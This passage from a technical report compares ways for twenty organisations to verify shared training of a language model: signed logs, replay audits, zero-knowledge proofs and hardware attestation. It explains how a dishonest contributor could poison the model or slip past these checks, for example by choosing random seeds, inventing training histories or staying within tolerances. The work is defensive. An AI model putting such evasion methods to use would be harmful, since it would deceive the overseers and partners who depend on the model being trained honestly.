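Each of the twenty organisations could keep its own certificate, but the certificates would have to fit together. For every round, an organisation's certificate should show that the organisation loaded the logged base model at the start, and should contain the hash of the signed update at the end. Each batch also needs a link to the data root, so that the certificate covers the data the organisation declared. The other organisations would still need to recompute the coordinator's averages.

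Local replay suits hospitals because their records never leave the hospital. But the passage hashes let anyone who can guess a sentence from a patient's report run an inclusion query to test whether it was in the training data. A hospital should leave these hashes out and commit to its batches with a secret random number instead, though outsiders could then no longer run inclusion queries themselves.

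Secure hardware could replace the obfuscated software. In *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026), an ordinary graphics processor does the training while a protected area of the main processor keeps a trusted copy of the model's state. The protected area secretly selects a few steps, recomputes all or part of their gradients, and stops the training if the results differ from the graphics processor's by more than a set tolerance. The protected area computes gradients much more slowly than the graphics processor, so the checks have to be rare, which makes them weak against an attack concentrated in a few steps.

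Until such systems are better tested, the simplest arrangement is for an auditor bound by confidentiality to visit each organisation and replay updates there. At a 1% rate, the auditor would check about five of each organisation's 500 updates. The auditor could use the organisation's type of processor to keep rounding differences small, but should bring a clean copy of the agreed software, because a dishonest organisation could have altered the version on its machines.

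## Proving training steps in zero knowledge

A replay audit requires someone to see the training data, so an auditor would have to visit each hospital. A zero-knowledge proof of training makes the visit unnecessary, because anyone can check it without seeing the data. However, computing the proof takes far longer than the training.

### What the proof states

For one training step, the organisation publishes a commitment cₜ to the parameters and the optimiser's state before the step, and a commitment cₜ₊₁ to both afterwards. The data root, the settings and the rule for generating random numbers are already public. The proof shows that the organisation knows parameters w and w′, optimiser states s and s′, and a batch B that meet three conditions:

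1. cₜ commits to w and s, and cₜ₊₁ commits to w′ and s′.
2. Every example in B belongs to the data root, and the declared randomness selects exactly these examples.
3. One step of the declared optimiser, starting from w and s and using B, gives w′ and s′.

In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025) use a statement of this kind. They include a hash of the settings in the public input, so a proof fails if the trainer used a different learning rate.

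For the twenty organisations, the first commitment would have to match the base model in the log, and the last the signed update. Proof systems use special hash functions because ordinary ones such as SHA-384 take a lot of computation to prove. The coordinator has both the base model and the update, so it can compute both kinds of hash and confirm that they refer to the same files.

### A step with one parameter

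Suppose a model multiplies its input by a single parameter w. The parameter is 3, and the batch contains one example with input x = 2 and label y = 5. The model predicts 6, so the squared error (wx − y)² is 1. The gradient is

2x(wx − y) = 2 × 2 × (6 − 5) = 4

With a learning rate of 1/8, the new parameter is 3 − 4/8 = 2.5.

Proof systems calculate with whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime, so the first stage is to convert every value to fixed point, meaning a whole number of small units. Units of one half are enough here. The parameter 3 becomes W = 6, the input 2 becomes X = 4 and the label 5 becomes Y = 10. Multiplying two such numbers gives an answer in quarters, which the equations must convert back to halves.

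The second stage is to write the step as equations, called constraints. P stands for the prediction, E for the error, G for the gradient and W′ for the new parameter. The last column repeats the step with the label changed to 1, so that Y = 2.

| Constraint | Label 5 | Label 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2P = W × X | P = 12 | P = 12 |
| E = P − Y | E = 2 | E = 10 |
| 2G = 2 × E × X | G = 8 | G = 40 |
| 8(W − W′) = G | W′ = 5 | W′ = 1 |

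Converted back from halves, the new parameter is 2.5 with the original label and 0.5 with the changed one. Both columns satisfy every constraint, so both proofs are valid. If someone changed the label before the organisation committed to its data, the organisation could honestly prove that it had trained as declared, and the model would still be poisoned. The proof does prevent the organisation from committing to label 5 and then training on label 1, because the example in the constraints must match the data root.

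The divisions in this example are exact, but most real ones leave a remainder. If W × X were 25, the first constraint would become 2P + R = 25, with P = 12 and a remainder R of 1. P and R also need range checks, as the entries of a hidden update do. Without these checks, if the numbers wrapped around at 97, a cheater could use P = 61 and R = 0, because 2 × 61 = 122, which wraps around to 25.

Rounding to fixed point also affects the trained model. Akgül and colleagues report that perplexity rose by 2 to 3% compared with ordinary fine-tuning. Their proof accepts results within a stated tolerance, so a patient cheater can make small changes that stay within it, as in a replay audit that allows a tolerance.

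### Proving a whole network

A language model performs billions of multiplications per step, and writing a separate constraint for each would be very slow. Most of these multiplications belong to matrix products, whose entries are long sums. A method called sumcheck proves the value of such a sum without the verifier adding up the terms.

Suppose the prover has committed to the numbers 3, 1, 4 and 2 and claims that they add up to 10. It treats them as the values of a formula f(a, b) at the points (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). The formula is linear in each variable when the other is fixed.

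1. The prover adds f(a, 0) and f(a, 1) and sends the result, 4 + 2a. The verifier checks that its values at a = 0 and a = 1 add up to 10. It then picks a random a, for example 5, where the result is 14.
2. The prover sends f(5, b), which is 8 − 2b. The verifier checks that the values at b = 0 and b = 1 add up to 14, then picks a random b, for example 3, where the result is 2.
3. The prover uses its commitment to show that f(5, 3) really is 2.

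A prover that claimed a total of 11 would have to send a wrong formula in step 1. Two different lines cross at most once, so the wrong formula would almost certainly give a wrong value at the random a. The prover would then need further false formulas, and the final check against the commitment would fail. *VeriLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a number system with about 2²⁵⁴ values, so a prover has almost no chance of guessing the verifier's choice. Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of 4,096 products takes 12 rounds. In practice, a hash of the messages so far usually replaces the verifier's random choices, which lets the prover work alone.

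Sumcheck does not cover functions such as the exponentials in a language model's attention layers. For these, Liao and colleagues use public tables of 65,536 permitted pairs of input and output, and the prover shows that every pair it used is in a table. It first merges each pair into a single number, using a random multiplier from the verifier. If the merged numbers are sᵢ for the pairs used and tⱼ for the table, the prover shows that

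Σᵢ 1 / (β + sᵢ) = Σⱼ mⱼ / (β + tⱼ)

Here mⱼ is the number of times the prover used table entry j, and β is a random number that the verifier picks after the prover has committed to the counts. For example, if the table contains 1, 2 and 3 and the network used 2, 2 and 3, both sides equal 2/(β + 2) + 1/(β + 3). If the network had used 5, the left side would include 1/(β + 5), and the two sides would be equal at only a few values of β, whatever counts the prover had chosen.

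Simpler functions don't need a table. Sun, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *zkDL*, describe exact constraints for ReLU, a common function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The prover splits each input z into its absolute value |z| and a sign s, which is 1 for positive numbers and 0 for negative ones. The constraints are

z = |z| × (2s − 1)

output = |z| × s

gradient passed back = gradient received × s

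For z = −3, the absolute value is 3 and the sign is 0, so both the output and the gradient passed back are zero.

### Joining the steps

Checking 500,000 separate proofs would be a lot of work for the verifier. Recursion reduces them to one by having the prover also prove that the earlier proofs pass verification. A combined proof shows that two earlier proofs are valid and that the first ends with the commitment where the second begins. Combining proofs in pairs would join the 50 steps of one update in six levels. Joining the rounds as well would require a proof that the coordinator computed the average correctly in each round.

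*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presents Kaizen, a system that produces a new proof after each training iteration, covering all the iterations so far. The proof stays the same size however long training continues, which helps the verifier. The trainer doesn't need to fix the number of iterations in advance, but must still prove each one.

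Sun and colleagues instead group similar operations from different layers and steps and prove each group together. The resulting proofs are much smaller in total than separate proofs of each operation. Operations can be grouped regardless of the order in which training performed them, because the prover has already committed to the values that connect them.

### What proofs cost

*Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (Garg, Goel and colleagues, 2023) presented the first practical system, which covered only logistic regression, a simple method with a single layer of parameters. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), Liang, Guo and colleagues reran it on their own hardware with about 1,000 parameters. The commitment took about an hour and the proof another ten minutes.

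A year later, Kaizen took 15 minutes per iteration of 16 images to prove the training of VGG-11, an image network with 10 million parameters. Sun and colleagues report less than a second per batch of 64 images for an eight-layer network of about the same size. The times are not directly comparable because Kaizen's includes recursion, and because VGG-11 applies many of its parameters at every position in an image, which takes much more calculation.

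For language models, researchers have concentrated on fine-tuning with LoRA. This method freezes the original parameter matrices and trains a small addition to some of them, the product of two thin matrices. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, an addition of rank 8 has about 65,000 trainable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix.

| System | Model | Proving time | Proof size | Verification time |
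|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues, as re-run by Liang and colleagues | Logistic regression, 1,000 parameters | 600 s, plus 3,690 s for the commitment | 350 MB | 30 s |
| Kaizen | VGG-11, 10 million parameters | 15 minutes per iteration | 1.63 MB | 0.13 s |
| VeriLoRA | OPT-13B, 13 billion parameters, LoRA | 249 s per step, plus 554 s once for the commitment | not reported; commitments take 233 MB | 3.7 s |
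| Verifiable Fine-Tuning | Size not reported, LoRA | 17 to 31 s per step | 4 to 6 MB for the whole run | under 0.2 s |

VeriLoRA's 249-second figure is for a single text example, with LoRA additions to only one kind of matrix in each layer. Committing to the frozen parameters takes longer than the proof, but the trainer can reuse the commitment for every step.

Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, measured VeriLoRA again as part of a survey of the resources proofs require. Wang also worked on VeriLoRA, so the test was not fully independent. With 2,048 tokens of input, one step of a 13-billion-parameter model took 327 seconds to prove and 47 seconds to verify. Even with 64 tokens, verification took 12.8 seconds, whereas Liao and colleagues report less than four seconds for all their models. The reason for this large difference is unclear.

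Neither paper's estimate of the slowdown is reliable. Liao and colleagues say that proving a training step takes about a thousand times longer than running it, but for their 3-billion-parameter model they report 122 seconds to prove a step and 0.89 seconds to run it, which is 137 times longer. Xia and colleagues report a slowdown of 11,100 times for a 7-billion-parameter model that took 253 seconds to prove. That implies an ordinary step of 0.023 seconds, but an A100 processor running at full speed needs about 0.18 seconds for that much arithmetic. The true slowdown is probably between a few hundred and about a thousand times.

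Each layer of a language model adds its result to its input, so the gradient needs a term for this direct path. The gradient formula in the preprint *VeriLoRA* (2025) omits this term. This may be only a misprint, but if the software follows the formula, its proofs cover a different procedure from ordinary LoRA training. A verifier therefore needs to check the constraints as well as the proof.

Mistakes in the software can also undermine a proof. Xia and colleagues found that, in a revised version of zkLLM, a system for proving a language model's output, the proof still passed after someone changed the model's weights. The code did not tie the weights to the claim.

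Akgül and colleagues report the fastest times, but these are hard to interpret without knowing the model's size. The paper estimates that a training step through one attention block requires a few million constraints. A block of ordinary size performs billions of multiplications on a few hundred tokens, so the proof must either use a shortcut for matrix products or leave out much of the frozen model's computation.

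### The cost for twenty organisations

None of these systems has proved the full training of a 1-billion-parameter language model, but the measurements allow a rough estimate. If proving time were proportional to model size, the 253 seconds for 7 billion parameters would become 36 seconds for 1 billion. The run's 20 billion tokens make about 9.8 million texts of 2,048 tokens, so the proofs would take about 11 years on one A100, or nearly seven months if the twenty organisations used one each. Ordinary training would take roughly 11 days on one A100.

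The real figure would be higher. Going from 7 to 13 billion parameters increased the proving time by only 30%, so using a smaller model probably saves less time than this estimate assumes. Full training also changes all the parameters at every step, so the organisations couldn't reuse a commitment as they can with LoRA. Liang and colleagues measured 124 to 142 seconds of commitment time per billion parameters. Over 500,000 steps, that adds about two years on one processor.

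The organisations could avoid most of this work by proving only a random 1% of the updates. Xia and colleagues propose research on this approach, in which the trainer commits to its work and later proves parts of it. By the low estimate, the proofs would take 41 days on one processor, or about two days per organisation. No auditor would see a hospital's records. The log already fixes the base models, updates and data roots, so an organisation would need the commitments that take more computation only for the selected updates. However, this approach would be no more likely to catch a false step than a replay audit at the same rate, and all the training would have to use the proof's fixed-point arithmetic.

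Organisations that want evidence that will withstand quantum computers face a further problem, because VeriLoRA's commitments depend on elliptic curves, which such computers could break. Hash-based commitments are probably safe, but Xia and colleagues found no system that uses them to prove a large language model from end to end. On a single block of a model, the hash-based version was about a third faster to prove, but its proof was seven times larger.

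### Proving how well a finished model performs

The name zkLLMPoT suggests a proof of training for large language models, but the system proves only how well a finished model performs on chosen text. As Liang and colleagues explain, they leave out the gradient calculation and the optimiser because proving every training step would take too long. An audit works like this:

1. The auditor chooses a measure, such as the average loss, and the range of acceptable results.
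2. The trainer commits to the model's parameters.
3. The auditor chooses the test texts and sends them to the trainer.
4. The trainer runs the model on these texts and proves that the committed parameters give the claimed result.

Because the trainer commits before it sees the texts, it cannot tune the model to them. But the proof does not show how the trainer obtained the parameters. The trainer could have used undeclared data or stolen the parameters.

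The one-parameter model shows how this differs from a proof of training. Suppose the trainer has committed to w = 2.5, and the auditor asks for the error on x = 2 with label 5. The trainer can prove that the error is zero, whether it trained the model or just typed in 2.5. If the false label had moved the parameter to 0.5, the squared error would be 16, and the audit would reveal the problem even though the proof of training would be valid. A backdoor would still pass unless the auditor's texts contained its trigger.

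Liang and colleagues' proofs take 41 to 59 seconds for models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for 13 billion, with 512 tokens of text. Verification takes less than half a second. They measured each type of operation separately, on artificial numbers, and added up the times, so a complete proof could take longer. They compare their times favourably with the time Kaizen needs for one training iteration, but the two systems prove different things.

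For the twenty organisations, this kind of proof could support the tests on updates. The coordinator could prove to an outside regulator that each new base model had a lower loss than the previous one on texts the regulator chose, without revealing the parameters. The proof would take about a minute per text, so a small test in every round would be practical.

### Proving that the data were authorised

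A data root shows only that the trainer fixed its data in advance. A regulator may also want to know that someone with the right to approve the data did so. Suppose a hospital group publishes a commitment to all the records it has cleared for research, and one of its hospitals trains on some of them. The hospital would then prove two things:

1. It computed every training step correctly from the records under its own data root.
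2. Every one of those records is also in the group's approved set.

A structure called a zero-knowledge set makes the second proof possible. Its owner can prove that an item is or isn't in the set without revealing the other items or how many there are. Proofs that combine both statements exist for linear and logistic regression models, which are far smaller than language models.

An approach that takes less computation is to skip the first statement. The group signs the data root, and the hospital publishes a proof that links this signature to the finished model. But the link doesn't establish that the hospital trained the model on those records, or that it used nothing else.

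Akgül and colleagues check permissions inside the proof of training. Each leaf of their data tree includes the example's source and licence, along with a hash of the code that prepared it. The proof can show that each batch used only permitted examples and that the number from each category stayed within a limit:

Σₜ M eₜ ≤ γ

Here eₜ marks the examples used in step t, M assigns each example to its categories, and γ lists the limits. A hospital could use this to prove that at most 5% of its examples came from children's records, without revealing which examples it used.

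Akgül and colleagues report no violations of these limits, but their software stops when it finds one, so a completed run could not contain any. The check also relies on the labels in the tree, so if an organisation labels a copied textbook as freely licensed, the proof will treat it as permitted. An independent owner's approval avoids this problem, but a poisoned record will still pass if the owner approved it.

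### A trainer that chooses its randomness

Training uses random numbers to order the examples and often to set the starting parameters. A proof can show that the trainer used the random numbers it declared, but not that it drew them fairly. An organisation could try many seeds (the starting values for a random number generator) and declare only the one that gave the most useful result.

The one-parameter model shows why this matters. Suppose the data contain two examples, both with x = 2, one labelled 5 and the other labelled 1. With a learning rate of 1/8, each step gives

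w′ = w − (1/8) × 4(2w − y) = y/2

The new parameter depends only on the latest label. If the false label 1 comes last, training ends at 0.5, and if the correct label comes last, it ends at 2.5. An organisation that prefers the first result has to try two seeds on average to get it. The data root is the same in both cases, and both proofs are valid.

In a larger data set, a single example has much less influence, but later examples can still matter more. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text weakened one of their backdoors, so an attacker might want its poisoned examples near the end. The chance that six given examples all fall in the last tenth of a random order is about one in a million. A computer could find a seed that produces such an order fairly quickly, because testing each seed only requires shuffling the list, not training the model. Finding a seed that puts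 all 250 poisoned documents in the last tenth would be impossible. Choosing the seed therefore gives an organisation some control over the order, but much less than arranging the examples freely would.

Making the seed public does not solve the problem if the trainer chose it. Akgül and colleagues offer both a public mode, in which anyone can recalculate the batches, and a private mode, in which a secret number determines them. In either mode, someone other than the trainer has to contribute to the seed. The twenty organisations could do this as follows:

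1. Each organisation logs its data root, its settings and a commitment to a secret random number a.
2. All twenty then jointly generate a random number b, as they would to select steps for a replay audit.
3. Each organisation uses H(a ‖ b) as its seed, and its proof shows that it did so without revealing a.

The organisation committed to a first, so it cannot choose a to suit b. The others do not know a, so they cannot work out the order of its batches. The same method would protect training that adds random noise to gradients for privacy. If the trainer could choose the noise, it could pick values close to zero, which would satisfy the constraints but provide little privacy.

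An organisation that dislikes its seed could still ask to start again, or complete several runs and publish only the proof it prefers. Liu and Sharma's rule that an abandoned attempt counts as a failure is therefore needed here too, and the log should register each attempt before the organisation learns b.

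## Choosing between logs, replay, zero-knowledge proofs and secure hardware

The twenty organisations have limited time and money for checking one another, and each kind of evidence covers something different. Besides the log, the replay audit and the zero-knowledge proof, they could use hardware attestation, in which a chip signs a statement identifying the program it is running.

| | Signed log | Replay audit | Zero-knowledge proof | Hardware attestation |
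|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it establishes | Who submitted which update, and when | The selected steps follow from the recorded data and code | The proved steps follow from the committed data and settings | A particular chip ran a particular program |
| Who the others must trust | Enough of the co-signers | The auditor, or most of an auditing committee | Whoever wrote the proof software and, for some systems, whoever set it up | The chip's maker and anyone with physical access to the chip |
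| What the contributor must keep | Signed records and, for recomputing averages, the updates | Batches, random seeds and saved states | The same as for replay, until the proof is finished | Attestations, tied to the log |
| What it reveals | Identities, hashes and timing | Training data, to the auditor | Commitments and the number of steps | The hash of the program |
| Cost to the contributor | Seconds per update | Storage, and sometimes slower training for the sake of exact results | Hundreds of times the training time for each proved step | Suitable chips and some loss of speed |
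| Cost to the checker | A few hashes | As much computing as the selected steps took | Usually seconds per proof | One signature check per attestation |
| Certainty | Almost complete for altered entries, none for dishonest training | At a 1% rate, 100 false steps escape 37% of the time | Almost complete for the steps proved | Depends on the secrecy of the chip's key |

A replay is only as reliable as the people who carry it out. *OVIG* assumes that most members of its auditing committee are honest and that the company doing the training keeps all the evidence. It offers no privacy for data that the committee has to see in a dispute.

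Zero-knowledge proofs don't need the committee, but some proof systems need a trusted party to generate public values. If that party kept the secrets used to generate those values, it could forge proofs. Regulators may also find proofs harder to judge than signatures, because as of 2025 Balan and colleagues knew of no widely adopted standard for zero-knowledge proofs.

### Hardware attestation

A chip that supports attestation contains a private key that software cannot read, along with the maker's certificate for it. One of the twenty organisations could use such a chip as follows:

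1. The chip sets up a protected area with encrypted memory and hashes the program that the organisation loads into it.
2. An auditor sends a new random number, so that nobody can reuse an old attestation.
3. The chip signs this number together with the program's hash.
4. The auditor checks the signature against the maker's certificate and compares the hash with that of the agreed training program.
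5. The program recomputes the data root, takes the 50 local steps from the logged base model and signs the update with a key that exists only in the protected area.

NVIDIA offers a protected area for running code on its AI processors, under the name Confidential Computing. Scher and Thiergart (2024) explain in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that it could let two parties run only code that both have approved, without giving either access to the other's sensitive data. Training in the protected area runs at close to normal speed, so a contributor could attest every update. Like replays and proofs, attestation does not detect poisoned records if the data root is valid.

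Chip makers generally don't promise that these protections will withstand physical tampering with the machine. In 2025, researchers showed that attackers with physical access could defeat the protections of current server processors. In some cases, they could extract the keys that sign attestations and use them to attest to a program that never ran.

This limit matters more in shared training than in cloud computing. A cloud customer needs protection from the data centre's operator, who could lose business by tampering with the chip. In shared training, the other nineteen organisations need protection from the chip's owner, who keeps it on site for all 500 rounds. Attestation therefore protects much better against an outside intruder who takes over a hospital's software than against the hospital itself. The organisations could put the chips in a data centre that none of them controls, but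 the hospitals' records would then have to leave the premises, although encrypted.

More secure hardware may come, but estimates of when differ. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that engineers could design and test a secure processor in less than two years and add it to existing AI chips. It would monitor the chip from inside an enclosure that would destroy the chip if it detected tampering. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, expect custom chips built for verification to take six to ten years, including certification and installation across whole data centres. They also object that a handful of companies own the designs, which is awkward when rival countries have to trust the result.

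### Proofs made after the fact

Suppose that two years after the run, a regulator asks an organisation to prove that it trained honestly in round 212. The organisation can still do so if it has kept the data, parameters and random numbers, because the proof does not depend on when it is computed. For the same reason, the proof does not show when the organisation chose those inputs.

The model with one parameter w shows what can go wrong. One training step on an input x with label y gives

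w′ = w − η × 2x(wx − y)

The organisation started at 3 and trained on a false label, which moved the parameter to 0.5. It kept no record at the time and now wants to hide the false label. It can look for any honest-looking history that ends at 0.5:

| History | Starting parameter | Learning rate | Input | Label | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 3 | 1/8 | 2 | 1 (false) | 0.5 |
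| Invented learning rate | 3 | 5/8 | 2 | 5 (correct) | 0.5 |
| Invented start and learning rate | −1.5 | 1/16 | 2 | 5 (correct) | 0.5 |
| Invented example | 3 | 1/8 | 5 | 13 | 0.5 |

All four rows satisfy the training equation, so the organisation could produce a valid proof of any of them. The last row is especially hard to question because an input of 5 with a label of 13 looks like an ordinary, slightly noisy example of the true pattern. If the organisation had logged its starting parameter and settings before training, it could not use the second or third row, and a logged data root would rule out the fourth.

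Inventing a training history for a model with a billion parameters is harder, because every parameter has to match. But an organisation that is allowed to choose its own starting point can declare the poisoned model as the start, take a few tiny training steps on clean data and prove those steps. Forgers of proof-of-learning records have also used convenient starting points.

A later proof is therefore useful only if a log fixed its inputs at the time. The signed update record already fixes most of them. The organisation also has to log a commitment to its random seed, and the state after each step if anyone is to check steps separately.

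A project should choose its hash function with later proofs in mind. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that proving an item belongs to a Merkle tree takes about 150,000 constraints with SHA-256 (for a tree of 20 levels), but only 1,500 with a hash designed for proofs (for 30 levels). Building a second data tree with such a hash before round 1 takes little effort and greatly reduces the computation needed for every later proof.

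Even a record made on time can describe training that never happened. As Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues point out, a company training alone could publish consistent hashes for an imaginary run while its machines did something else. The twenty organisations are better protected because the coordinator receives and uses each update, so any training history an organisation gives must end at that update.

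The evidence also has to be kept. If a hospital deletes a patient's report at the patient's request, it can no longer replay or prove any step that used the report. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues treat missing evidence as a failed check and do not allow the auditor to draw another step instead, because a cheater could otherwise avoid detection by deleting incriminating files. Hospitals would need an agreed exception for deletions logged before the auditor drew a step.

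### The cost of checking 500,000 steps

The speeds of existing systems give a rough idea of what the example run would cost to check. These figures are only an illustration, because the systems use different methods on models of different sizes. In an earlier version of the VeriLoRA paper, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *zkLoRA*, report 249 seconds to prove one fine-tuning step of a 13-billion-parameter model. For all the steps of the example, that gives

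500,000 × 249 s = 124.5 million s ≈ 4 years

| Method | Model it was tested on | All 500,000 steps | Random 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriLoRA proofs, 249 s per step | 13 billion parameters, LoRA only | about 4 years | about 2 weeks |
| Kaizen proofs, 15 minutes per step | 10 million parameters | about 14 years | about 7 weeks |
| Training Witnesses, 19% extra training time | 2.02 billion parameters | not applicable | about 2 days |

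The VeriLoRA row assumes a single graphics processor. If the twenty organisations shared the four years of computation equally, each would need about ten weeks. Kaizen's network has only a hundredth as many parameters as the example's, but Kaizen still takes longer, partly because its software runs on ordinary processors instead of graphics processors.

VeriLoRA's model is 13 times larger than the example's, but each of its steps covers one text, while a step in the example covers about 20 texts of 2,048 tokens. VeriLoRA also trains only a small addition to a frozen model. Counting tokens instead of steps gives an estimate of about 11 years for the example.

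The four years are for proving alone. Liao and colleagues list another 554 seconds for commitments, which they say cover the intermediate results of the calculation. The trainer can reuse the commitments to the frozen parameters, but the intermediate results change at every step. If the trainer had to redo all the commitments at each step, the total would be nearly 13 years. The verifier would need 22 days to check 500,000 separate proofs at 3.7 seconds each, or five hours to check a random 1%.

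Ordinary training for the example takes roughly 11 days on one A100. At the highest overhead that Liu and Sharma report for their largest model, the Training Witnesses software would add about two days, including the replay of 1% of the steps. The overhead might be higher on a single processor, since Liu and Sharma measured it on two. The verifier can read the certificate as a stream on one processor core, without storing all of it.

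Two weeks of proofs and two days of witnessing would give about the same chance of catching a false step, provided the false steps change enough of the model for the witnessing software to detect. Proofs take longer but remove the need to trust obfuscated software on the suspect's computer. Srivastava and colleagues, who favour replay, object that the cryptography behind proofs is hard to scale and that approximating some functions can make the model worse.

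### The dispute over the largest runs

Governments that wanted to limit the most powerful AI systems would face this choice on a far larger scale. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) examine how countries could check each other's use of thousands of AI chips over several months. They propose six kinds of evidence, including security features in the chips, devices that monitor network traffic, and whistleblowers. They think a determined country could probably get around the technical measures until researchers solve a long list of open problems.

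Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that Baker and colleagues estimate the overhead of zero-knowledge proofs at about 500,000 times the training itself, and expect such proofs to expose the model's architecture.

In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argued that this problem comes from the way existing systems work and is not inherent in such proofs. They propose that the trainer commit to its work during training and later prove only small random samples of it. For a model with 405 billion parameters and a training budget of $100 million, they estimate an overhead of 2 to 10%. Their design works like this:

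1. Before training, the trainer publishes one hash that commits to a private description of the training procedure, the data set and the starting parameters. The auditor publishes a commitment to a secret random seed.
2. The auditor picks random examples from the data set, and the trainer runs one complete step on them and proves it. This ties the description to a real computation.
3. At every training step, the processors compute Merkle roots of six intermediate arrays in each layer, such as its input and output, and add them to a public hash chain.
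4. Independent devices on the network hash the traffic between machines, so that the trainer cannot publish hashes for an imaginary run.
5. At the end, the auditor signs the last link of the chain and then reveals the seed, which determines what it will check.
6. The trainer reloads the stored parameters, reruns the selected steps and proves that the results match the published hashes and the recorded traffic.

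The proofs check the floating-point arithmetic that the processors actually perform, including its rounding, so the trainer does not have to switch to fixed point. But the shortcuts that make matrix products cheap to prove in other systems require exact arithmetic. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues instead check 4,605 random entries of most matrix products. If 1% of the entries in a product are wrong, the chance of missing them all is

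0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵ ≈ 10⁻²⁰

By their count, this reduces the work for one step from 5.5 × 10¹⁸ constraints to 2.6 × 10¹³. Proving a step would still take about seven hours on 1,024 processors and cost about $14,000.

Much of the gap between the two estimates comes from sampling. Most of the 2 to 10% pays for making the training exactly repeatable and hashing it as it runs. The budget for proofs is only $326,000, which covers about 10,600 checks of single operations or layers and 10 complete steps out of an assumed 100,000. Proving every step, at $14,000 each, would cost $1.4 billion, 14 times as much as the training.

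Proving ten complete steps gives only weak evidence about a whole run. If 1% of the steps were false, the run would escape detection about 90% of the time, unless one of the smaller checks happened to hit a false operation. The paper's figure of about four escapes in 100,000 for such a run assumes that the auditor samples 1,000 steps. Complete proofs of that many steps would cost $14 million, more than the upper end of the estimated overhead.

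The design is much better at catching a trainer that uses far more data or computing than it declared, which is its first intended use. If the trainer uses α times the declared amount of data, Q random checks of the inputs reveal this with probability

1 − α⁻Q

Seven checks are enough to catch a doubling of the data with 99% probability. In the 13-billion-parameter model of Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents made up only 0.00016% of the training data. If an attacker added that many without declaring them, catching the addition with the same probability would take nearly three million checks, by the same formula.

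Several parts of the estimate are still unmeasured:

- Repeatable training slowed a 7-billion-parameter model on eight processors by 1.6 to 8.2%, with the largest slowdown on the longest texts. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues apply these figures to a model nearly 60 times larger.
- Large runs often split each layer among the processors of one machine. The available repeatable settings for this traffic lose 64 to 89% of its bandwidth, and the software meant to avoid the loss does not exist yet.
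- The estimate of 0.5 to 1.5% for hashing assumes optimised software. The version they tested added 1.6 to 3.3%.
- They assume that each processor can prove a million constraints per second, which they concede may be optimistic.
- The cost of proving a step assumes 2,048 tokens of text, but a run of this size processes millions of tokens per step.
- Keeping the parameters from the last 100 steps takes 81 TB, but sampling from all 100,000 after training would take 81 PB. The alternative is to recreate them exactly from occasional checkpoints.

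The riskiest assumption is that the backward pass, which computes the gradients, can be proved for a full language model in native floating-point arithmetic. Nobody has yet done this. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues set a model of a million parameters as the first target, and accept that a fundamental obstacle there would force them to redesign the protocol.

They nevertheless forecast a deployable proof of concept within about 36 months, or by the middle of 2029, if researchers make coordinated progress on 13 open problems. The central proof has not yet been tested at small scale, so that date is more a research target than one a regulator could plan around. One of the open problems is training across several sites under different control, so the design doesn't yet cover a run like the twenty organisations' either.

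### Partners, hospitals and strangers

Partners who can share their data should combine a co-signed log with replay. They can realistically replay much more than 1% of the steps. If a round takes 20 minutes to compute, replaying 10% of the steps would take each of the twenty organisations about 17 hours over the whole run. This would give them a 69% chance of detecting an attacker that concentrated 250 undeclared documents in 11 steps, compared with 10.5% if they replayed 1%. They would have to select steps individually and save, or exactly recreate, the states within each round. They have little use for zero-knowledge proofs unless a customer who is not allowed to see the data asks for evidence.

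Hospitals that cannot share records need the same log, with secret random numbers added to the data tree. For now, their best check on the training is an auditor, bound by confidentiality, who replays randomly chosen updates on site. Attestation also helps against outside intruders, but it shouldn't replace the auditor, because each hospital physically controls its own chips.

Zero-knowledge proofs already suit some narrower claims by hospitals, such as a finished model's loss on texts that a regulator chooses. Xia and colleagues also describe proofs that a trainer limited each example's influence and added the declared amount of random noise, which would matter to a hospital that had promised its patients this protection. Proving a random 1% of the updates is not yet realistic, but the hospitals can keep that option open by logging a second data root in a form suited to proofs.

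Anonymous contributors have signed no contract, and nobody can visit them. An open run should therefore assign them public data in a fixed order so that anyone can repeat their work. It should keep the log on a public blockchain that also holds their deposits. Most of them could not afford to make zero-knowledge proofs, and attestation is weakest when the chip is in a stranger's home.

The deposit has to be large enough to make cheating unprofitable. If a contributor saves an amount c by skipping an update and loses its deposit D when a check catches it, which happens with probability p, it has no reason to cheat as long as

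p × D > c

At a 1% checking rate, the deposit has to exceed 100 times the cost of computing one update. This reasoning relies on OVIG's assumption that participants want to maximise their payoff under the system's rules. A backdoor attacker may have other aims, so the organisers of an open run also have to cap each contributor's weight in the average and test the model thoroughly before anyone relies on it.

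## Tracing harm to a contributor and repairing the model

Suppose a doctor discovers, after round 500, that the finished model gives the same wrong diagnosis whenever a report contains a certain phrase. All 10,000 updates have valid signatures, but nobody knows which of them taught the model to respond to the phrase. The organisations would need to do the following:

1. Stop all routine deletion and give copies of the log, the updates and the base models to someone outside the dispute, along with the exact input and output.
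2. Check that the cause is poisoning or a training fault and not an ordinary mistake.
3. Find the rounds in which the behaviour appeared.
4. Rank the contributors by their effect on it.
5. Repeat the training without the suspects to see whether the behaviour disappears.
6. Hear the suspects' replies, exclude whoever was responsible and repair the model.

To find the rounds, an investigator gives the input to each of the 500 saved base models and measures the loss on the wrong diagnosis, which falls as the model learns the backdoor. A backdoor can fade and return, so testing every model is safer than repeatedly halving the range. A patient attacker changes the model only a little in each round, so the first wrong answer may come long after the first poisoned update. The investigator should therefore look for where the loss began to fall.

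### Tracing poisoned examples

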